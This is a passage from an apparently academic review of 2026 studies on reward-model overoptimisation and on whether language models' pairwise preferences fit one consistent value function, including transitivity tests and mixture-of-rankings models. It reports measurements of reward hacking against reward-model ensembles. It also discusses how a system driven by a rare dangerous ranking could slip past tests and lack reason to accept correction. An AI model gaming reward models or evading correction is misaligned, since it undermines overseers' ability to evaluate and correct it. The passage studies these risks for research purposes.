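A developer can also measure how unfamiliar a reply is, whether or not the reward models agree about it. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) trained a small network to predict a reward model's internal features on typical replies. The network predicts badly on unusual replies, so the method subtracts a constant multiple of its error from the reward model's score. In principle, this can catch a mistake that all the models in an ensemble share. It would probably miss the drift towards lists, since lists were common enough in the data to look familiar.

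On school mathematics problems, accuracy reached 79.3 per cent when replies were chosen by the reward model alone, then fell to 71.5 per cent at 512 replies per problem. With the penalty, accuracy at 512 replies was 81.1 per cent. In a separate comparison, also at 512 replies, accuracy rose from 71.2 per cent with no penalty to 72.5 per cent with a penalty weight of 0.2 and 81.0 per cent with a weight of 0.8. It dropped to 79.8 per cent when the method ignored the reward model and chose the most typical reply.

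On harder problems of other kinds, ignoring the reward model and choosing the most typical reply worked best. In one set, this gave 22.1 per cent accuracy, compared with 1.7 per cent when choosing by the reward model alone and 11.0 per cent when the penalty was added. Caution helped there mainly because the reward model was misleading. When the reward model is informative, the same caution discards useful information. Yu and colleagues make this criticism of an earlier method, which keeps the whole distribution of chosen replies close to the original model's and so also blocks replies that are unusual because they are better.

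Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *Pessimism's Paradox*, report that caution can make reward hacking worse. They trained three versions of a language model, with different degrees of caution about moving away from its starting point, then optimised each against an ensemble of three reward models. Their measure of reward hacking rose from 31.1 to 43.0 to 145.8 as the first stage became more cautious. This is weak evidence, because three results would fall into that order by chance one time in six. They suggest that caution makes the model's replies less varied, but the three versions' replies were almost equally varied before the second stage began. The experiment also tested caution about moving away from a starting point, not penalties on uncertain rewards, so it provides little evidence about such penalties.

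A defender of expected value can answer this evidence as in the lava case, by blaming the prior. The mean of an ensemble leaves out the prior knowledge that very strange replies are rarely excellent. Suppose the true rewards of such replies have mean 0 and variance 1, and the ensemble's mean has an error variance of 4. If the ensemble gives one of these replies a score of 5, its expected reward is, by Bayes' rule, only 5 × 1/(1 + 4) = 1. On this view, expected value with the right prior already discounts strange replies, and a variance penalty is a rough substitute for that prior when it is missing.

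The two approaches differ when the ensemble's score is low. If the ensemble gives an unfamiliar reply −5, Bayes' rule raises the estimate to −1, while a penalty lowers it further. This rarely matters in best-of-n sampling, where only the top score counts, but it matters when every available reply is unfamiliar and the system must still choose one. A developer with time could instead ask people to compare the replies on which the reward models disagree. That would reduce the uncertainty due to scarce data, but it would not find an error that all the models share, because they would not disagree about the replies it affects.

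## Whether language models' preferences fit a single value function

Language models make choices of their own when people use them to settle moral dilemmas, judge other systems' work or pick products. If those choices fit a single value function, developers can estimate, inspect and try to change that function. If they don't, the estimated function may be one that none of the model's individual choices follow. In this research, a model's preference means a pattern in its choices, whatever the cause.

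### Asking the same question many times

Much of this work builds on *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025). They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible states of the world, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and asked 23 language models which of two they would prefer, "A" or "B". Because a model may answer differently each time, or favour whichever option comes first, they asked about each pair 20 times, ten times in each order. They recorded each preference as a frequency, such as choosing the parrot in 14 of 20 answers. There are 124,750 possible pairs, so by default their method picks about 9,000 informative ones.

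The next step is to find scores that reproduce the frequencies. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the chance that option i beats option j is

σ(θ_i − θ_j), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))

and θ_i is option i's score. A lead of 1 gives a 73 per cent chance of winning.

Mazeika and colleagues used a Thurstone model instead. It treats the utility of each option as a new draw from a bell curve every time the question comes up, with mean μ and variance v. The chance that x beats y is

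Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(v(x) + v(y)) )

where Φ(z) is the chance that a standard bell curve gives a value below z. If x leads by 1 and both variances are 0.5, x wins 84 per cent of the time. If the variance of y rises to 3.5, x wins only 69 per cent of the time, although the means have not moved. Both models assume one underlying ranking and treat departures from it as noise.

### How well one ranking fits

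The fitted utilities predicted 92.0 per cent of GPT-4o's choices on pairs left out of the fitting, compared with 50.3 per cent for a random chooser. Utilities fitted the choices of more capable models better, and those choices contained fewer cycles. In the largest, under 1 per cent of randomly chosen triples formed a cycle, compared with the 25 per cent expected if a coin toss decided each pair.

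Maximising expected value depends on the spacing of the scores as well as their ranking. In a Thurstone or Bradley-Terry fit, the spacing reflects how often a model's choices contradict each other. In von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, it reflects choices among lotteries, so the two spacings can differ. Mazeika and colleagues therefore also asked models about lotteries, such as an even chance of $100 or nothing, and compared each lottery's fitted utility with the average utility of its outcomes. The gap shrank as models became more capable.

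The evidence on completeness is weaker because it rests on how decisively a model chooses, and a model that must answer "A" or "B" cannot report that it has no view. A better test would improve one option slightly, as in the example of the clinics with the added garden, and check whether the model still splits its choices evenly.

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, repeated the procedure with seven newer models and outcomes from four domains: government policies, and lives saved among the followers of a religion, an animal species or the people of a country. A single ranking for each model and domain predicted 94.4 per cent of held-out choices on average, and never less than 88.9 per cent. The fit was worst for policies, where the average was 92.1 per cent. Some choices in the other three domains were probably easy because the outcomes could be compared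 by number of lives.

The last step in a language model's computation looks much like a Bradley-Terry model. The network gives each possible next word or symbol a score u, and the program picks "A" over "B" with probability σ((u_A − u_B)/τ), where the temperature τ controls how random the output is. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, prove that this is equivalent to adding random noise to each score and picking the option with the highest total. The choices still may not follow a consistent ranking, because the scores belong to the labels "A" and "B" in one particular prompt and depend on everything in that prompt, including the rival option.

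Buchanan and Foster had twelve models choose between investments described by expected return and risk. Each model's rankings were transitive or very nearly so. But changing the order of the options, or adding a third that was plainly worse, could change how strongly a model favoured one investment over another. These shifts changed which investment a model chose only when two were nearly tied.

### Preferences that do not work as incentives

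If a model's ranking of outcomes works like a person's desires, offering it something it ranks highly should make it try harder. Zhou and Ackerman tested this with a writing competition. They told a model that if its entry won, a sponsor would fund an outcome from either the top or bottom third of that model's own ranking. The tasks were essays, summaries of grant proposals, reports on technical failures and translations from Chinese. Three language models then judged each pair of entries, with no information about which outcome was tied to which entry.

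Across 8,400 pairs, the entry written for the preferred outcome won 51.2 per cent of the time, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 48.7 to 53.6. None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable effect. Bigger differences in utility did not produce one, and neither did letting the models reason before they wrote essays.

The judges could detect better work. When the prompt urged the model to try hard, its entry won 76.8 per cent of the time, and 25 of the 28 combinations showed a clear improvement. Calling the model "world-class" instead of "skilled" raised the win rate to 61.2 per cent. When success was tied to a harmful cause, the win rate against a prompt with no sponsor fell to 40.5 per cent.

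The models may not have believed that any sponsor existed, but the harmful causes changed their writing even though those would have been equally fictional. More likely, training had taught the models to respond to harmful requests and demands for effort, but not to rewards of this kind. Zhou and Ackerman did not test the most advanced models, and preferences could still influence other behaviour. Mazeika and colleagues found that when asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, larger models more often gave the answer with the highest fitted utility. A fitted value function may therefore predict what a model says it would choose, but not how hard the model works for it.

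### Strong stochastic transitivity

A single ranking can predict most of a language model's choices and still be the wrong way to model them. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) tested whether noise around one ranking could explain the remaining inconsistencies.

The study used seven open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, with 7 to 35 billion parameters. Each of the four tasks had 50 items, which made 1,225 pairs. The models chose the funnier of two jokes, the larger of two US cities, the isotope with the longer half-life, or the pedestrian a runaway car should hit. The pedestrians came from the Moral Machine, a large online survey about self-driving cars. Each pair appeared in both orders and under four versions of the instructions, with randomly chosen letters as labels.

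The test relies on a condition called strong stochastic transitivity. Let p_ij be the probability of choosing i over j. Then

if p_ij ≥ 1/2 and p_jk ≥ 1/2, then p_ik ≥ max(p_ij, p_jk)

For example, if a language model picks A over B 70 per cent of the time and B over C 80 per cent of the time, it should pick A over C at least 80 per cent of the time. This holds in any statistical model of choice that adds the same kind of noise to every item's score, because A's lead over C is the sum of A's lead over B and B's lead over C.

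Chawla and colleagues sorted the items by their average winning rate and measured how far each triple fell short of the condition. Random sampling alone produces some shortfall. To find out how much, they fitted a curve that relates the gap between two items' winning rates to the chance that one beats the other, then simulated 1,000 datasets from it. (The curve stands in for the unknown scores, an approximation that works best when the scores are not too widely spread.)

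The real shortfalls were larger than the simulated ones in nearly every case. They remained significantly larger when the researchers analyzed one version of the instructions and one order at a time, so pooling different prompts did not cause the excess. The excess varied greatly. It was about 0.0002 for Qwen 3.6 35B on city populations and 0.092 for OLMo 3 7B on the moral dilemmas.

Chawla and colleagues go too far in concluding that no single ranking, however noisy, can explain the choices. The noise may differ between items, as it does in the Thurstone model of Mazeika and colleagues. Suppose parks have a mean of 1 and schools a mean of 0, both with a variance of 0.5, while clinics have a mean of 1.1 and a variance of 8. Parks then beat schools 84 per cent of the time and clinics narrowly beat parks, but clinics beat schools only 65 per cent of the time. This breaks the condition even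 though the means form one ranking.

A true cycle of preferences is harder to reconcile with a single value function, because when the options' values are modelled as independent bell curves, the option with the higher mean is always chosen more than half the time. Chawla and colleagues found a cycle in GPT-OSS 20B, which chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete.

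### A mixture of orderings

Their own explanation is that a model's choices come from several rankings, each of them consistent. Pooling consistent rankings can produce cycles, as in the majority vote over clinics, parks and schools. Language models learn from text by millions of authors with incompatible values, and later from many annotators, so it would not be surprising if their output reflected more than one ranking. In the mixture Bradley-Terry model, the chance that i beats j is

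p_ij = Σ_k π_k · [α_k / 2 + (1 − α_k) · σ(θ_ik − θ_jk)]

Here π_k is the share of comparisons that follow ranking k, and θ_ik is item i's score in that ranking. The number α_k is the chance that the model picks by an even coin toss instead of comparing the items. Chawla and colleagues included it because models often say they are picking at random, especially in hard moral cases.

Each fit allowed up to five rankings and used a prior that favours fewer. The effective number of rankings, exp(−Σ π_k log π_k), where π_k is the weight on ranking k, summarises a fit. It is 1 if one ranking has all the weight and 5 if five share it equally. For people's answers to the Moral Machine, the weights were 0.59, 0.26 and 0.15, giving an effective number of 2.57.

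| Chooser | Moral dilemmas | Half-lives | Jokes | City populations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.89 | 4.08 | 1.64* | 2.99 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.86 | 1.99 | 2.00 | 2.18 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.93 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.12 | 1.00 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.43 | 1.00 | 3.49* | 4.86 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 2.81* | 4.48 | 1.88 | 3.03 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 2.85 | 2.97* | 1.00 | 1.11 |
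| People | 2.57 | – | – | – |

An asterisk marks a fit in which the sampling algorithm did not settle down properly.

Some of the rankings make moral sense. The most common human ranking puts protecting children and pregnant women ahead of protecting executives and criminals, and Gemma 4 31B always follows a similar one. The second human ranking gives priority to doctors and executives instead. Gemma 3 12B, an earlier model from the same family, has two rankings that match neither human ranking.

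Other rankings reflect confusion about facts. Denver is the 19th largest city in the United States, but two of DeepSeek-R1's rankings, with a combined weight of 41 per cent, place it third among the 50 cities on the list, and the ranking with the most weight places it 41st. These rankings differ over facts rather than values, so a mixture of rankings in a moral task could also come from unstable beliefs about the people or consequences involved.

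The researchers checked that the extra rankings did more than fit noise by hiding all comparisons for a fifth of the pairs and predicting them from the rest. In most cases the mixture predicted the hidden comparisons at least as well as a single ranking did, with the largest gains on moral dilemmas and half-lives.

The mixture does not account for all the intransitivity. Eight of the 28 fits found only one ranking, even though the transitivity test had rejected a single ranking with uniform noise in those cases too. In two other fits, the effective number of rankings was close to the limit of five. In tests on artificial data, the method recovered up to four rankings well, but it was less accurate when there were five, when the rankings were similar, or when many choices were random. Chawla and colleagues also note that noise correlated across items can look like a mixture, and that they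 have no independent evidence that the rankings correspond to anything inside the models.

A more basic difficulty is that the data show only how often each item beats each other item, and different mixtures of rankings can produce the same frequencies. Suppose a model ranks clinics first, parks second and schools third half the time, and reverses this order the other half. Every pair then splits evenly. The same happens if the model uses all six possible rankings equally often, or chooses by coin toss in each comparison. The method favours one of these explanations only because of the assumed shape of the curves and the prior.

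### Seven moral principles

Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, made no assumptions about curves. They chose seven principles, including fairness, loyalty and care for people's physical wellbeing, and asked five models which of two violations was worse. Each set of questions covered all 21 pairs of principles. Six sets of stories at different levels of severity, each in two orders, gave 12 sets of questions per model and 60 in all. The researchers read the probabilities of the answers "1" and "2" directly from the model's output, so the figures contain no sampling error.

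They then checked each set against three descriptions:

| Description | Requirement | Sets that met it |
|---|---|---|
| One ranking | The higher principle wins each pair with probability at least 0.5 | 36 of 60 |
| One decisive ranking | The higher principle wins each pair with probability at least 0.9 | 8 of 60 |
| Any mixture of rankings | Some mixture reproduces all 21 probabilities exactly | 13 of 60 |

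If pairwise choices among seven items were made by coin toss, they would form a single ranking in only about one set in 416. The models' choices did so in 36 of 60 sets, which is good evidence that their preferences are ordered. GPT-5.2 was the most consistent, with a single ranking in 10 of its 12 sets and a decisive ranking in six of those 10.

The low figure for mixtures is the surprising result, because it counts against the explanation that Chawla and colleagues offer. Their mixture, coin tosses included, is a special case of the one that Wasson and colleagues tested, which allows any rankings with any weights. For three options, every such mixture must satisfy

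p_xy + p_yz − p_xz ≤ 1

A single ranking can match a language model's majority choices even when no mixture of rankings gives its choice probabilities, and the reverse can also happen. If the model always chooses x over y and y over z, but chooses x over z only half the time, one ranking describes its majority choices. No mixture gives the probabilities, because any ranking that puts x above y and y above z also puts x above z. If the model instead chooses x over y, y over z, and z over x 60 per cent of the time each, a mixture fits the probabilities, but no single ranking fits the majority choices because they form a cycle.

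The mixture test is very strict for a confident model. With probabilities of 0.99, 0.99 and 0.95, the left side is 1.03, slightly over the limit of 1, so the set fails even though the model is nearly always consistent. Many of the 47 failures may be this small, and a mixture could still be a useful approximation in those sets.

Presenting the same stories in the opposite order changed the ranking or the violations of transitivity in 26 of 30 cases. In one set, Grok ranked harm to people's bodies as the most serious violation in one order and the second least serious in the other.

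When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's 12 sets, these problems disappeared. Both a single ranking and a mixture of rankings then fitted four of the five models, and their average rankings were nearly the same. But for GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, the average ranking matched none of the individual sets. Mazeika and colleagues also average over both orders of the options, so a model that always picked the first option would look indifferent. Chawla and colleagues fitted their mixtures to answers pooled over orders and instructions, so some of their rankings may reflect the wording of the prompt.

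All five models answered without reasoning first, which may have made them less consistent. *Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) tested models on completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence, and found that models that reason before answering satisfy these conditions more often. But several of the models in the mixture study reasoned and still failed the transitivity test.

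### Prices that do not add up

A model with transitive preferences may still be inconsistent about how strong those preferences are. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) asked six models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, to judge what a person with certain stated preferences would pay for flights, apartments and hotel rooms. The study concerns the value function a model attributes to someone else, which an AI assistant has to estimate.

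Researchers asked language models for the most a person would pay for a single item. They also gave the models two items with listed prices and asked how much the second price would have to change to make the person indifferent between them. Suppose a model answers that a tenant would pay up to $2,000 for one apartment, listed at $1,900, and up to $2,300 for another, listed at $2,100. The tenant would gain $100 from the first and $200 from the second, so the second price would have to rise by $100 to make the tenant indifferent. If the model instead says the second price would have to fall by $50, that answer favours the first apartment, while its earlier answers favour the second.

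Six models each answered 300 questions 15 times. Ford and colleagues divided the questions into nine groups and gave every item the dollar value that best fitted the answers. They still rejected a single set of values in all nine groups for five models and in four groups for the sixth, Qwen 3.6 27B. The typical error was between 1.6 and 6.1 per cent of the listed price for flights and apartments, and 18.9 to 44.9 per cent for hotels. The models clearly favoured opposite offers under the two ways of asking in 2 to 12.5 per cent of comparisons, depending on the model.

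The test assumes that giving up a dollar matters equally whatever one buys, which may not be true for a tenant on a tight budget. People also answer such questions inconsistently, and the study includes no human answers for comparison. Even so, an assistant that averages over candidate value functions needs to know how strong preferences are, and in this study the measured strength depended on the form of the question.

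### How a good fit can coexist with cycles

A fitted ranking can predict a model's preferences with high accuracy even when they show significant intransitivity. Accuracy counts only how often the ranking picks the more frequent winner, while strong stochastic transitivity also constrains how often that winner should win. Suppose a model prefers A to B 90 per cent of the time, B to C 90 per cent of the time and A to C 70 per cent of the time. The ranking A, B, C predicts all three winners, but strong stochastic transitivity requires the model to prefer A to C at least 90 per cent of the time. With 200 answers per pair, the shortfall is about six standard errors and almost certainly not due to chance.

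The preferences could also contain many true cycles. A 94 per cent accurate ranking of 50 items gets about 74 of the 1,225 pairs wrong. If the two items in a wrong pair are ten places apart in the ranking, they form a cycle with each of the nine items between them. If all 74 pairs were like this, there would be more than 600 cyclic triples among the 19,600 possible, or about 3 per cent. If all the errors involved neighbouring items, there might be hardly any cycles.

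The choice of items also affects how well a single ranking fits. A list that runs from receiving a coffee mug to the discovery of a new particle contains many easy comparisons, whereas 50 jokes may contain few. The models in the mixture study were also fairly small, and Mazeika and colleagues found that consistency improves with scale. A single ranking is a reasonable tool for predicting most of a large model's choices, but it is a poor guide to close decisions, where uncertainty about values matters most.

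### Why the weights are not credences

A mixture weight of 0.6 means that 60 per cent of choices follow a ranking, whereas a credence of 0.6 means that the ranking has a 60 per cent probability of being right. The planning assistant gives U1 a credence of 0.6. If it maximises expected value without error, it always picks clinics over parks, and it always picks the even split over either. A system that follows U1 in 60 per cent of its choices and U2 in the rest picks clinics over parks only 60 per cent of the time and never ranks the split first.

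The frequencies also depend on the temperature, a setting the developer chooses for sampling answers. If a model picks clinics 60 per cent of the time at a temperature of 1, it will pick them about 98 per cent of the time at 0.1, even though it has received no new evidence about clinics.

The two numbers could coincide if a system chose a value function at random, in proportion to its credences, and then acted on it. Someone would have to show that a language model works this way. Choices alone also do not separate credences from value weights.

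### Acting on a mixture

Suppose the mixture describes a system well, and the system funds clinics in 60 per cent of cities and parks in 40 per cent. This is worse than the even split under both U1 and U2, like the lottery that the moral parliament's delegates would give up. The system also has no reason to consult anyone, because in each city it acts as if it were certain. The argument that uncertainty makes an AI accept correction therefore does not apply to it.

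Such a system is also harder to test. If one of its rankings is dangerous and determines 5 per cent of its choices, 20 tests will miss that ranking more than a third of the time. The average score could look acceptable no matter how bad the rare choices were. A developer should therefore ask important questions in several wordings and examine the spread of answers before fitting any function to them.

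Training can change how often a model chooses each option. Mazeika and colleagues simulated an assembly of citizens and trained a small Llama model to match its preferences, which raised agreement with the assembly's majority from 73.2 to 90.6 per cent on held-out questions. But a model trained to match the assembly's distribution of answers learns to reproduce the citizens' disagreement. To get a compromise, the developer would have to include compromises among the options and reward the model for choosing them.

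### Separating noise, plurality and uncertainty

All these studies required a choice between two options or a single number, which leaves several explanations open. Suppose a model picks clinics over parks 60 per cent of the time. It may hold U1 and choose very noisily, with β, the reliability of its choices, at about 0.04. It may follow U1 and U2 in a ratio of 60 to 40. Or it may have credences of 0.6 and 0.4 and maximise expected value with some noise, with β at 0.2. Adding the even split as a third option, and then telling the model that a typical resident chose clinics over parks, would give these results:

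| Explanation | Clinics | Parks | Even split | Clinics over parks after the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise around U1 | 39% | 26% | 35% | 60% |
| Mixture of U1 and U2 | 60% | 40% | 0% | 60% |
| Uncertainty between U1 and U2 | 35% | 23% | 42% | 84% |

A preference for the third option, the split, shows that a model mixes value functions. Further evidence is needed to tell whether the model is uncertain about which one is right, because a model that applies the city council's fixed formula would also favour the split. An uncertain model should accept a small loss to ask residents first, whereas a model without that uncertainty would do so only by mistake.

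A language model may also pick clinics more often just because the prompt mentioned them, so the experimenters should vary how informative the evidence is. An uncertain model should change its answers a great deal if the prompt says a resident chose clinics carefully, and not at all if the resident chose them by tossing a coin. If both prompts have the same effect, the model is reacting to the mention of clinics and not to the evidence in the resident's choice.

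Experimenters could test whether a ranking persists by asking two questions in the same conversation on which U1 and U2 disagree. If each answer independently follows U1 with probability 0.6 and otherwise follows U2, both answers will follow the same function 52 per cent of the time. If the model settles on one function for the whole conversation, both answers will always follow the same function. Since a model may simply be keeping its second answer consistent with its first, the experimenters should sometimes insert a first answer it did not give and check whether the second is consistent with that too.

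A model that answers immediately has no earlier step in which to choose a ranking. Wasson and colleagues note that the same prompt gives the same probabilities every time, and that the only randomness is in drawing the answer from those probabilities. A model that reasons first could settle on a ranking in its written reasoning. Researchers could sort its answers by the principle used in the reasoning and check whether the preferences in each group are transitive. They could then replace that reasoning with reasoning based on the rival principle. If the model's choices on new pairs switch to the rival ranking, the mixture of rankings describes how the model decides as well as how often it picks each option.
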